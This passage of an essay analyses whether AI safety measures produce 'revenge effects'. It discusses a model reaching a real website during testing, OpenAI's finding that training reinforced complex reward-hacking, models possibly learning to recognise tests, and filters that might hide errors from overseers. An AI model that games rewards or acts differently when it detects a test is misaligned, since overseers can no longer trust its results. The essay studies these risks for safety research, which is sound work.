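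It also covers only faults that researchers already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that other parts of safety research are much harder to check, such as judging whether a body of evidence shows that a future system will be safe. AI systems could make errors in that work without intending sabotage, and both human reviewers and other AI systems could miss them. Developers would then have the false sense of security that Karnofsky described. The paper argues for this risk but does not measure it, and success on ten measurable faults is not evidence for or against it.

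### The four mechanisms in AI

Of the four mechanisms behind earlier revenge effects, added complexity has the clearest evidence in AI. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the testing company had invented a target whose name happened to match that of a real website. This was harmless until someone left the internet connection open and the model could not reach its practice target. The model had been told it had no internet access, which misled it much as the valve signal misled operators at Three Mile Island. Predictive guardrails also add a part that can be wrong, though the experiments do not establish that they do more harm than good.

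Selection may explain some of the results. Developers reward a model for completing tasks and try to block the ways it cheats. If they block mainly the simple tricks, the complicated ones still earn rewards and become more common. OpenAI found that training had reinforced complex cheating, which increased during a run that contributed to its research model. But the company associates more complex cheating with more capable models, and it has not compared this run with one in which nobody blocked the simple tricks. Training against deception could similarly favour models that recognise tests, but the evidence for this is just as incomplete.

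The only evidence for risk compensation comes from the online race game, in which people took more chances when a setback was less likely. The testers who switched off safeguards did so to measure what the models could do, and relied on containment to keep the models from doing harm. They might have done the same with weaker containment, so their decision is not clear evidence of risk compensation.

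A model trained on text about misaligned AI learns the behaviour that the text describes. Nobody becomes less careful and nothing accumulates, so this fits none of the four kinds of revenge effect.

There is no evidence yet that AI safeguards create a stored hazard, like the fuel that builds up in forests. Filters might create one if they hid a model's minor faults from the people who could correct them, or if users who rarely saw an error stopped checking the model's work. To test this, researchers could give some teams a model with a filter that removes every small error and other teams the same model without the filter, then introduce in both groups a serious error that the filter misses. If the error did more damage in the teams with the filter, that would show that a hazard had built up.
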